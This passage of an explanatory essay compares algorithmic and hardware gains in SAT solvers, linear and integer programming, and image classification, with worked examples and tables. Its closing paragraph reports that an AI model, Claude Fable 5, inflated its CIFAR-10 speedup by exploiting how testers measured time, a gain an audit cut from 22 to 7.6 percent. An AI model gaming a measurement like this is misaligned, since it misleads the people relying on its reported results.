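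Solvers also depend on large amounts of memory more than the time-leap test could show. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that several runs crashed after the competition moved from machines with 128 GB of memory to machines with 30 GB. The crashes happened while reading huge formulas or checking the proofs that solvers must supply for formulas they claim have no solution. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 problems, and the runner-up solved 321.

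The organisers choose many new problems each year, so the totals do not show how much solvers improved between 2025 and 2026. But the 2026 results give some idea of how much additional hardware helps. According to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that competed, the winner on one core solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The winner on 32 cores solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the only qualified entry on 800 cores solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds each. The 800-core entry had 32 times as much processor time per problem as the single-core winner and solved only 25 more problems, though it had to finish each in a twenty-fifth of the time.

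The 2026 single-core winner combined Kissat, a leading solver, with Satsuma, a tool that looks for symmetries. If swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, a solver does not have to search both versions of the same possibility. Satsuma also helped the 32-core winner, so at least part of that result came from a better algorithm, not just more cores.

### Solvers written by AI

Language models now write parts of some SAT solvers, and occasionally whole ones. Early experiments limited the models to changing small parts of an existing program. In *AutoSAT*, language models rewrote a CDCL solver's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide choices such as which variable to try next. The improved solver beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 test sets, but beat Kissat on only four. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a similar system that tailors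 heuristics to particular types of problem.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let AI agents change entire solvers, starting with five from the 2024 competition. Over 70 rounds, one language model planned changes and another carried them out, using results on the 2024 problems as feedback. An automatic check removed faulty versions, including 11 that crashed on some problems and four whose answers or proofs failed checks. The three best resulting solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 problems.

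AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 problems in the same tests, 13 fewer than the best evolved solver. Yu and colleagues ran these tests outside the official competition. On the competition's own machines, AE-Kissat-MAB had solved 327, seven fewer than on theirs. The change of machine thus made about half as much difference as 70 rounds of automated improvement.

Yu and colleagues called the 2025 winners "human-designed", but Green and colleagues write that AE-Kissat-MAB's developers had also used language models to optimise it. The comparison was therefore between two solvers developed with help from AI.

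Green and colleagues had an AI agent write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. The agent saw 80 percent of the formulas in a family, and the researchers kept the other 20 percent for testing. Each solver took about an hour and a half to produce and cost $37 on average. On 64 percent of the families, the specialised solver matched or beat the best of four past competition winners. The average improvement was fivefold counting the time to check the answers, and twelvefold excluding it.

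Many of these solvers avoided the usual search. One recognised formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved by counting that they had no solution, because they required more rooks than the rows could hold. This is algorithmic progress, but each solver only has to work on one type of formula. The solvers do not have to be reliable, because a separate program checks every answer.

Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred of their early specialised solvers into a general one, which they say won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They apparently mean the ranking on formulas that have a solution, since SAtRes names the combination of Satsuma and Kissat as the overall single-core winner.

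As with Stockfish, these gains take a lot of compute during development, even if the finished solver runs on a single core. Yu and colleagues tested their evolving solvers on 800 computing nodes, and training the language models took far more hardware than any earlier method of writing a SAT solver.

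## How much faster did algorithms make linear and integer programming?

Companies use linear programming (LP) and mixed-integer programming (MIP) to find the best of many workable plans, such as the cheapest or most profitable way to schedule aircraft or run factories. The best-known claim that algorithms have improved faster than hardware comes from this field. The claim is that between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms made a planning problem 43,000 times faster to solve, while better computers made it only 1,000 times faster.

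That was a single, unusually favourable problem. On average, algorithms contributed about as much as hardware to progress in LP up to 2004, and probably less afterwards. They contributed more in MIP, where estimates of the gain range from 50-fold to more than a million-fold.

### A small planning problem

Suppose a workshop makes cabinets and tables. A cabinet takes six hours of work and one sheet of wood, and earns $500. A table takes four hours and two sheets, and earns $400. The workshop has 24 hours and six sheets a week. If it makes *x* cabinets and *y* tables, it wants to

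- maximise 500*x* + 400*y*
- with 6*x* + 4*y* ≤ 24 (hours), *x* + 2*y* ≤ 6 (sheets), and neither *x* nor *y* below zero.

This is a linear program because the profit and the constraints only multiply the unknown quantities by fixed numbers and add them up. The best plan is three cabinets and one and a half tables, for a profit of $2,100.

If the workshop can't sell half a table, *x* and *y* must be whole numbers and the problem becomes an integer program. In a mixed-integer program, only some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Rounding the LP answer does not solve the integer problem. Rounding up to two tables would take 26 hours in total, and rounding down to one would cut the profit to $1,900. The best whole-number plan is four cabinets and no tables, for $2,000.

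MIP is much harder than LP in general, and progress on the two has differed, but writers often confuse them. For example, Hernandez and Brown discuss Bixby's solver tests under the heading of linear programming, although the test problems were mixed-integer.

### How the solvers work

The workable plans in the example form a four-sided area. Its corners are making nothing, four cabinets, three cabinets with one and a half tables, and three tables. If a linear program has a best plan and its workable plans form an area with corners like these, at least one corner is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at a corner and moves to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. In the workshop it goes from $0 to $2,000 to $2,100, then stops because the next corner earns only $1,200. An early use of the method was to find the cheapest adequate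 diet from 77 foods. This took ten people with hand-operated calculators 120 person-days, according to *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (Grötschel, 2014).

Every linear program also has a related problem called its dual. In the example, the dual is to find the lowest total value of the workshop's hours and wood at which selling them would bring in at least as much as making furniture. The answer is $75 an hour and $50 a sheet, which again comes to $2,100. The dual simplex method applies the simplex method to the dual. In the mid-1990s, researchers were surprised to find that this was usually faster in practice than applying it to the original problem.

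Barrier methods, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the interior of the set of workable plans. A penalty near the boundary keeps them inside, and they gradually reduce it as they approach the best plan. They need few steps, but each step requires solving a large system of equations.

Better theory does not always produce faster programs. The ellipsoid method of 1979 provably runs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which nobody has proved for any version of the simplex method. But Grötschel called the ellipsoid method a "total failure" in practice. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), researchers got astonishing results when they replaced it with the dual simplex method, which lacks that guarantee.

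MIP solvers use LP inside a larger search called branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. In the workshop, this gives one and a half tables, so the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with at most one table and one with at least two. The second branch gives a whole-number plan worth $1,800. The first gives three and a third cabinets and one table, worth $2,067, so the solver splits it again and finds plans worth $1,900 and $2,000. Each LP answer is an upper limit on what any whole-number plan in its branch can earn, so the solver can drop a branch whose limit is below the value of the best whole-number plan found so far. Large problems can produce millions of these subproblems, called nodes.

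Cutting planes reduce the need to branch. Adding an eighth of the hours constraint to a quarter of the wood constraint gives *x* + *y* ≤ 4.5. The workshop makes a whole number of items, so *x* + *y* can be at most 4. This cutting plane rules out the fractional plan but no whole-number plan. Once the solver adds it, the LP answer is four cabinets and no tables, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

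Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins, for example by removing constraints that can never matter. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Robert Bixby, who founded the companies behind two leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, described a customer's model with only 51 variables. Without presolve, branch and bound had improved neither its best plan nor its upper limit after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes, because the variables could keep increasing together without limit. In a simplified version of the model, the solver can avoid this by rounding a constraint, much as in the cutting-plane example.

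### Where the 43,000-fold claim came from

In a 2010 report on federal computing research, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors. Its main numerical example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. A production-planning linear program would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and algorithms of the time, but took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 of this 43-million-fold speedup to processors and 43,000 to algorithms.

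The figures match a test in which Bixby ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4, using an LP with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version, which he started in November 2002, took 29.8 days. The 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version.

The 82 years was not measured. It is apparently the 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 to allow for the slower computers of 1988. The algorithmic factor was therefore measured, but the hardware factor is a round estimate. The problem would probably not have fitted into the memory of an ordinary 1988 workstation, so the factor of 43 million is for a task that few people could have attempted at the time.

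On a log scale, algorithms supplied about 61 percent of the gain, because their factor of 43,000 is about 15 doublings and hardware's factor of 1,000 is about ten. Grace found the example in a 2009 talk by Grötschel and thought it was very likely chosen to show large speedups.

The council acknowledged that progress in speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics was hard to measure, because the quality of the results had changed as well as the speed. Its only numbers for "many areas" were this one LP and a 30,000-fold gain in MIP that Grötschel also cited. The *New York Times* then repeated the general claim. *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a post by the University of Washington's computer science department, reports that the newspaper quoted Ed Lazowska, who had co-chaired the council's working group, as saying that algorithms had brought gains that "make even the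 exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial". Even in Grötschel's example, hardware supplied two-fifths of the gain.

### Averages over many linear programs

Bixby also compared LP solvers on a broad collection of real problems, combining several tests to cover the whole period. The largest test had 680 problems. Grötschel (2004), in *OR on OR*, presented the results for 1988 to 2000. The 1988 baseline was the primal simplex method, Dantzig's original version. The fastest of the primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier methods of 2000 was 2,360 times faster, and machines had become 800 times faster. By 2004, the algorithmic gain was 3,300-fold and the machine gain 1,600-fold. That average algorithmic gain was about a thirteenth of the gain on the planning model, and algorithms accounted for about 52 percent of the total speedup on a log scale.

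The hardware factor depends heavily on the old machine used for comparison. The factor of 800 comes from comparing a Sun 3/50 workstation with a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. Replacing the Sun with a Compaq server from around 2000 gave a factor of 900, but replacing a Cray X-MP supercomputer with that server gave only 10. With the Cray as the baseline, hardware would have supplied less than a quarter of the gain up to 2000. Much of the 800-fold improvement was therefore a fall in the price of computing speeds that a few rich organisations already had.

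Bixby wrote in 2017 that LP algorithms had improved little since 2004 and that practitioners considered LP a solved problem. He disagreed with them because slow LPs still stalled about 2 percent of MIPs. On one scheduling model, the first LP took 18 hours, and exploring 1,710 nodes took 92 days. In the mid-1980s, just before LP software's fastest period of improvement, experts had also thought it had progressed about as far as it could.

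### Bixby's tests of MIP solvers

For MIP, Bixby ran the versions of CPLEX released from 1991 to 2007 with their default settings on 1,852 real problems (Hernandez and Brown give 1,892). He had removed duplicates, easy problems and a few whose LPs were too hard from a library of 2,791. Leaving out the easy problems probably raised the measured gain, because they offer less room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that the time limit lowered it.

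The 2007 version of CPLEX was 29,530 times faster than the 1991 version, with an especially large gain in 1998. Speed doubled about every 13 months, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown give for 21 years of CPLEX and Gurobi releases. They knew of no related field with more measured progress in algorithmic efficiency over the period. Gurobi's first version, from 2009, was about as fast as the last CPLEX version in the test. Bixby multiplied the gains of six later Gurobi releases to get a further 43-fold speedup, and estimated a total speedup of over 1.3 million times since 1991.

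Much of the mathematics behind these gains was old. Ralph Gomory had developed cutting planes in the 1950s, but most commercial solvers relied on plain branch and bound until 1998. Newer solvers combine many kinds of cuts with presolve, faster dual simplex code, and heuristics that look for good whole-number solutions early. On one supply-chain problem, the 1997 version of CPLEX explored 489,870 branch-and-bound nodes, and the 2007 version explored 12.

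In that supply-chain example, the plans also got better, which speed tests don't measure. The planners had simplified the problem by fixing some decisions in advance, because solvers could not find good plans for the original model. Later solvers handled the original model in about 100 seconds and found plans that were 20 percent better.

### How much did hardware contribute to MIP?

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a machine-independent solver speedup of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015. The optimisation researcher Dimitris Bertsimas and his colleagues compare this with a hardware speedup of 570,000 times. Multiplied together, the two give a speedup of about 450 billion times, to which solvers and hardware contributed almost equally on a log scale.

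The hardware figure is close to the growth in speed of the world's fastest supercomputer between 1993 and 2013, from about 60 billion to 34 quadrillion operations per second. Supercomputers gained much of that speed by adding processors, which also made them more expensive, and a MIP solver could use only a small part of the added speed. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much faster a typical user's problem would run on a newer computer.

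Other experts used much smaller hardware factors for similar periods. Nemhauser (2013), in *Integer Programming*, assumed a factor of 1,000, compared with solver gains of about 600,000. Bixby estimated, without running the time-leap test, that today's solver on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on today's machine. Given his solver gain of 1.3 million, that estimate implies a hardware factor of roughly 4,300.

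### Old and new solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured the hardware speedup in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran CPLEX's network simplex code, which had not changed between the 2000 and 2019 versions, on 16 problems. The average time fell from 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III to 56 seconds on a 3.6 GHz Core i7, a factor of about 20. When the newer machine was fully loaded with other work, the time rose to 121 seconds and the factor fell to about 9.5.

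Doubling every two years would have made hardware about 1,000 times faster over two decades. The measured speedup was much smaller, partly because later processors gained most of their power from additional cores, which don't speed up old code that runs on one core.

Koch and colleagues measured algorithmic progress by comparing the best result from three solvers of 2000 to 2003 with that from the leading solvers of 2019 and 2020. They found that algorithms had become about nine times faster for LP and 50 times faster for MIP. The newer solvers could use eight threads, while the old ones ran on one. Any gain from using several cores therefore counted as algorithmic progress, although it also required the new hardware.

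Individual problems varied enormously. These examples from Koch and colleagues compare an old solver on the Pentium III with a new one on the Core i7, so the speedups include hardware:

| Problem | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Time, old | Time, new | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw03 | 131 | 24 | 54 s | 1.62 s | 33 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 |
| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 1,393 s | 1.49 s | 935 |
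| cap6000 | 16,768 | 1 | 268 s | 0.10 s | 2,680 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 |

If hardware made each problem 20 times faster to solve, algorithms sped up the first problem by a factor of less than two and the last by a factor of more than 2,000. The problems that took longest in 2001 generally sped up the most.

The average of 50 also understates progress on problems that the old solvers could not finish. In a 2017 benchmark set of 240 problems, the new solvers could solve 156 that the old ones could not. The comparison favours the new solvers somewhat, because the set included only problems that at least one solver of its time could finish within four hours. Standard solvers still could not solve five problems from a 2003 collection, and researchers used 103,680 processor cores on one of them just to improve the best known plan.

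These omissions may help explain why Koch and colleagues found much slower progress than Bixby. Their 50-fold gain over two decades is a doubling about every three and a half years. Gurobi's tests showed almost as large a gain between 2009 and 2017 alone. Koch and colleagues also used public problems, and their earliest solvers were released after the large speedup of 1998.

The table compares the estimates, with the algorithmic share on a log scale:

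| Estimate | Period | Algorithms | Hardware | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, one planning model (Grötschel) | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 | 61% |
| LP, average (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 52% |
| LP, average (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 42% |
| MIP (Nemhauser) | 1991–2013 | 600,000 | 1,000 | 66% |
| MIP (Bertsimas and colleagues) | 1991–2015 | 780,000 | 570,000 | 51% |
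| MIP (Bixby) | 1991–2017 | 1,300,000 | 4,300 (implied) | 63% |
| MIP (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 57% |

Estimates of the solver gains for MIP since 1991 differ by a factor of about two, mostly because they cover different periods, while estimates of the hardware gains differ by a factor of 570. Using Nemhauser's hardware factor would raise the algorithmic share estimated by Bertsimas and colleagues from 51 to 66 percent. The estimate by Koch and colleagues is the most reliable of these because they measured both the solver and hardware gains, though it covers only two decades and leaves out problems that old solvers could not finish.

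### Algorithms chosen for GPUs

Grötschel predicted in 2014 that single processor cores would not get much faster, so solvers would have to use parallel processing to keep benefiting from new hardware. This is difficult for the simplex method, which he said "can't be efficiently parallelized", because each move depends on the one before. Barrier methods were more promising, but GPUs are not well suited to solving the large systems of equations that these methods require at each step.

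A different approach is to choose an algorithm that suits GPUs. In 2021 David Applegate and colleagues introduced PDLP, a solver that keeps a trial plan and a trial price for each scarce resource, and adjusts them in turn. Let *c* be the list of profits, *b* the supplies of each resource, and *A* the table of how much of each resource each product uses. One step changes the plan *x* and the prices *y* as follows, with *s* and *t* as small step sizes:

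- *x*′ = max(0, *x* + *s*(*c* − *A*ᵀ*y*))
- *y*′ = max(0, *y* + *t*(*A*(2*x*′ − *x*) − *b*))

The expression *c* − *A*ᵀ*y* is the profit on each product after paying for its resources at the current prices. In the workshop, the method can start with no furniture and prices of zero. Production then grows until it needs more hours or wood than the workshop has. This raises the prices, and the higher prices reduce production. The swings get smaller until the plan settles at three cabinets and one and a half tables, with prices of $75 an hour and $50 a sheet.

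Nearly all the work is multiplying *A* by lists of numbers, and a GPU can compute many of the products at once. But the method may need many thousands of steps, and it usually gives less precise answers than the simplex or barrier methods. PDLP adds techniques such as restarts and better scaling to speed it up. PDLP's first version ran on ordinary processors, and other researchers soon adapted it to GPUs.

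By 2025 NVIDIA had released cuOpt, an open-source GPU solver that includes a method of this family, and Gurobi had added a method of this kind to its own solver. GAMS (2026), which sells optimisation software, says that GPUs long had little effect on mathematical optimisation but that this is changing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also cites the growing use of GPUs for LP as evidence that solvers are still improving.

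Most of the gain from these solvers depends on having both the new algorithm and the GPU. On a single processor core, a PDLP-style method is often slower than the best older methods, and simplex code would gain little from a GPU. Koch and colleagues' approach of running unchanged code on a new machine would therefore attribute almost none of the improvement to the GPU and count the rest as algorithmic.

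GPUs will probably speed up MIP less than LP. Branch and bound solves long series of LPs that differ only slightly, and the dual simplex method can start each one from the previous solution, while a PDLP-style method benefits less from doing so. Adding parallel workers to the search does not always help either. GAMS and the developers of two parallel solvers found that using more than ten workers did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

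## How much less computation does image classification need than it did in 2012?

An image classifier chooses a label for a picture from a fixed list. Training AlexNet, which won the leading contest in 2012, took 44 times as much computation as training a 2019 network to the same accuracy. A later statistical study estimated that the computation required had halved nearly twice as often as this comparison implies, though with a wide margin of error. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because little room for improvement remains on the test they rely on.

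### The evidence in 2013

Grace had plenty of data on computer vision, but it measured accuracy without compute, so it does not show whether a winning program had a better method or just a bigger computer. Her main source was the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenges, which began in 2004. Programs had to decide whether a photograph contained a certain kind of object, or find where in the photograph it was. In some years the organisers also ran the new programs on an earlier year's photographs so that scores could be compared. Scores generally rose, although progress at locating objects was slow in 2011 and some scores fell.

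Her figures for other kinds of machine learning have the same gap. Programs that work out the grammar of sentences went from 60–77 percent accuracy in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992 and 93.2 percent in 2008, though the tests differed. In speech transcription, the error rate fell by about the same number of points each time the training data grew by a fixed factor. The speech researcher Roger Moore extrapolated that error-free transcription would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recorded speech.

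Grace concluded that progress in percentage accuracy had diminished steeply in many areas, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. Percentages can exaggerate a slowdown. The rise from 90 to 93.2 percent was only about three points, but it removed nearly a third of the errors.

LeCun credited AlexNet's contest victory to fast GPU code. According to his email, its error rate was 15 percent when everyone else had 25, and its developers could train a network in about a week on one machine and spent eight months trying variations. At the time, nobody had worked out how much compute later networks would need to match AlexNet.

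### Training a network and using it

AlexNet's contest used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The standard version has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, according to Codesota's *ImageNet-1K*. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a network's best guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the network's five best guesses, which makes allowance for photographs that show several things but have only one label.

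AlexNet takes about 0.77 billion operations to classify one image. Training takes about three times as many per image, because it also involves computing how to adjust the network's parameters. The training run went through the 1.28 million images 90 times, so it took 3 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The finished network could classify about 350 million images with the same compute.

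Hernandez and Brown concentrated on training because they wanted to know which systems people could afford to build. The computation needed to classify each image matters more to people who run a finished network. In the few cases Hernandez and Brown checked, it fell at a similar rate. For example, the number of operations per image needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years.

### The 44-fold saving

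Hernandez and Brown trained an open-source version of AlexNet, which reached 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, compared with the 83.0 percent AlexNet's developers had reported. They then trained later designs, mostly with the standard settings, and counted the passes through the images each one needed to match 79.1 percent. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the passes by the number of images and the operations per image. For EfficientNet, the newest design, they used figures from its developers.

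These networks each set a new record for the least compute:

| Network | Year | Passes through the images | Operations to classify an image (billions) | Training compute (10¹⁵ operations) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
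| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more computation per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes through the training data. ShuffleNet used much less computation per image than GoogLeNet, though it needed more passes. Some newer networks did not reduce the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38 percent more, although it could reach a higher final accuracy.

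Hernandez and Brown calculated that training efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's Law, with a doubling every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. Together the two gains would make the training run nearly 500 times cheaper, and algorithms would account for about 61 percent of the gain on a log scale. Hernandez and Brown did not measure how much GPUs had improved, so the 11-fold figure is an assumption.

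They also tried a harder target, the 92.9 percent top-5 accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50. They reported that the compute needed fell tenfold in about four years, with efficiency doubling every 17 months. These numbers are doubtful, because OpenAI, where both researchers worked, published a list of efficiency records whose compute figures for this target imply a 23-fold saving. The result is weak evidence that the rate hardly depends on the target.

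The cost of training fell much faster than the number of operations. In Stanford's DAWNBench contest, the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 within a year. Cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and code that used the chips more fully all contributed to this 184-fold fall, so it cannot be compared directly with the reduction in operations.

### What produced the saving, and what the figure leaves out

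Hernandez and Brown credited several ideas, including sparser connections between layers, batch normalization (which rescales the numbers passing through a network) and automated searches for good designs. They did not measure each idea's contribution separately. Part of the saving came from choosing a network of the right size. ResNet-50 needed 2.1 times less compute when they shrank it to match AlexNet's lower accuracy, while AlexNet was already the right size for that accuracy.

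The measured saving also depends on how the learning rate is set. This rate controls how much a network changes after each batch of images, and the standard settings cut it sharply after 30 passes through the data. Many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, the measured saving often grew two- to fourfold. They kept the stepped schedule for AlexNet, so the smoother schedule counts as progress since 2012. That is reasonable if people in 2012 did not know to use one, but one or two of the five and a half doublings may come from this change in schedule.

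The 44-fold figure covers only the final training run. Developers usually train many networks before they settle on a design, and EfficientNet's automated search used additional compute. The figure also omits the compute saved on failed runs by techniques that make networks easier to tune. Every network was trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the comparison doesn't measure gains from larger datasets.

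As with AlphaGo, the figure also leaves out the progress that made the first result possible. Hernandez and Brown thought such progress might cut the computation needed 100-fold or more, but they did not test this on the image classifiers of 2011.

In a more speculative calculation, they combined their result with OpenAI's earlier estimate that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Algorithms became 25 times more efficient over that period, so what they called effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. If chip speed doubled every two years, faster chips contributed only a factor of about eight to the 300,000-fold growth, and the rest came from spending more and using more chips at once. On a log scale, spending and parallel computing account for about two-thirds of the rise in effective compute, algorithms for a fifth and better chips for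 an eighth.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's model

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results for 124 networks tested on ImageNet and estimated the compute used to train each one, usually from its design and the number of passes through the images. They left out new versions of old networks, which might benefit from newer software, and designs found by automated search.

They assumed that a shortage of either compute or data limits a network's accuracy. Their equation for top-1 accuracy, with the values they estimated, is

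accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*), where

- *C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × *t* + 0.154 × ln(compute)
- *D* = 1.783 + 0.019 × *t* + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here *t* is the number of years since 2012, and compute and images are multiples of what AlexNet used. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With AlexNet's 1.28 million images, the equation predicts these accuracies:

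| | Methods of 2012 | Methods of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's compute | 60.7% | 78.4% |
| 1,000 times AlexNet's compute | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Newer methods alone add 17.7 points of accuracy and more compute alone adds 14.3, but together they add only about 23. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, as it can be in chess, because accuracy rises more slowly as it approaches the limit set by the data.

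According to the equation, a year of better methods raises *C* by 0.159, as much as a 2.8-fold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed halves about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many resampled versions of their data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95 percent range of 3.55 to 25.40 months. At the fast end of that range, algorithms improve almost seven times as fast as Moore's Law, and at the slow end they improve slightly more slowly than Moore's Law.

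The fit was unstable because quite different sets of values explained the data almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed that methods improved at a constant pace, because they had too few early networks to test whether the pace had changed. The nine-month figure is therefore an average over the period and does not show that progress was steady.

They used the equation to divide the gains in accuracy between pairs of well-known networks, averaging over the possible orders of the factors:

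| Networks compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Better algorithms accounted for most of the early gains, up to networks such as ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101. Compute and data mattered more for later networks such as ViT-e and BiT-L. Nearly all the algorithmic gains came from using compute more efficiently. The estimated improvement in the use of data was so small that it might be zero.

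Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms and hardware had contributed roughly equally, and Ho and colleagues later summarised the result the same way. But the compute column measures how much computation developers used, which also grows when they spend more, so better hardware alone would account for a smaller share.

### Why nine months instead of sixteen?

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the computation needed to reach 60 percent top-1 accuracy, about AlexNet's level, already halves every 7.7 months. Within the model, then, the ease of matching AlexNet's accuracy explains little of why Hernandez and Brown found slower progress, although Erdil and Besiroglu suggested it as the reason.

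The model's predictions become extreme at harder targets. Its equation limits accuracy to about 86 percent with the methods of 2012 and AlexNet's images, however much compute developers use. The model gives a halving time of three weeks at 88 percent, but that target is above the limit, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast methods improved.

Their other explanation was that Hernandez and Brown had missed improvements in GPU software, but these should have little effect on estimates based on counting operations. A better explanation may be that the open-source AlexNet started training from better initial values than the original, which made the old network look more efficient than it was.

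The disagreement may not be real. The range of 3.55 to 25.40 months easily includes 16, so the two studies are compatible.

### ImageNet since then

ImageNet now leaves little room to measure progress. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, a third-party list updated in May 2026, gives the best top-1 accuracy as 91.0 percent. Codesota also classes the benchmark as saturated, meaning near its ceiling or without meaningful improvement for at least two years. Some of the remaining errors are in the dataset, where a network that correctly identifies a mislabelled picture is marked wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) describes wrong labels, overlapping classes and duplicate images.

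Developers also stopped training their best classifiers on ImageNet alone. Google first trained BiT-L and the largest of its early Vision Transformers on a private collection of about 300 million images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. By Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, training on that many images would have raised the 2012 limit on accuracy from about 86 to 89 percent.

Pretraining makes a count like Hernandez and Brown's harder to interpret. A pretrained network may need very little further compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but only because its developers already used a great deal to pretrain it. If they adapt the same network to many tasks, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the pretraining compute to count toward ImageNet.

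### Speed records on small images

Small contests still measure training efficiency directly. In contests on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images in ten classes, each 32 pixels square, competitors try to train a network to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible. According to *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), the leading CIFAR-10 entry in the DAWNBench contest took a little over an hour when a team from fast.ai, a machine-learning research group, joined that year. The last winner, in 2019, took ten seconds on eight GPUs. Another 2019 program, by David Page, took 26 seconds on one GPU of the same type, which is about a third of the GPU time.

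*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) estimated that Page's program would take about 10.4 seconds on a newer A100 GPU. The record on that chip fell to 6.3 seconds in 2023 and 3.29 in 2024. Training time therefore halved only about every three years from 2019 to 2024. The contest attracted far less effort than ImageNet had, and Page's program was already very efficient.

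Jordan added improvements one at a time to a simpler program whose settings were already well tuned:

| Change, in the order added | Passes needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 45 | 18.3 |
| Set the first layer in advance, using statistics of the images | 21 | 8.0 |
| Make the other layers start by passing their input on unchanged | 18 | 6.8 |
| Let certain parameters learn 64 times faster | 13.5 | 5.1 |
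| Use Lookahead, which smooths the changes made during training | 12 | 4.6 |
| Average the answers for six versions of each test image | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Mirror each image on alternate passes instead of at random | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compile the code | 9.9 | 3.29 |

Compiling the code saved 14 percent of the time without removing any operations. The timing excludes the compiling itself, which can take several minutes.

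Most techniques saved a similar number of passes whether Jordan added them early or removed them from the final program. Making the layers pass on their input saved three passes out of 21 when Jordan added this technique early, a factor of 1.17. Removing it from the final program raised the number of passes from 9.9 to 12.8, a factor of 1.29. The same technique can therefore give a larger factor when the rest of the program is better, which is one reason to be careful about multiplying the results of ablations, as with KataGo.

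In 2011 the best method for CIFAR-10 reached 80.5 percent accuracy and used 26 times as much compute as Jordan's program, which reached 94 percent. Jordan therefore attributed the whole improvement to algorithms. A slower version of the program reached 96 percent with 20 times as much compute as the 94 percent version, still less than the 2011 method used.

AI systems have since entered the contest. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, describes a test in which three AI models were asked to speed up the record program, with which a company called Hiverge had reached 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 failed, but Claude Fable 5 reduced the time to 1.828 seconds, mainly by starting with shrunken images and enlarging them during training, as ImageNet competitors had long done. The automatic timer had shown a 22 percent improvement, but this fell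 to 7.6 percent after an audit removed changes that only exploited the way the testers measured time.

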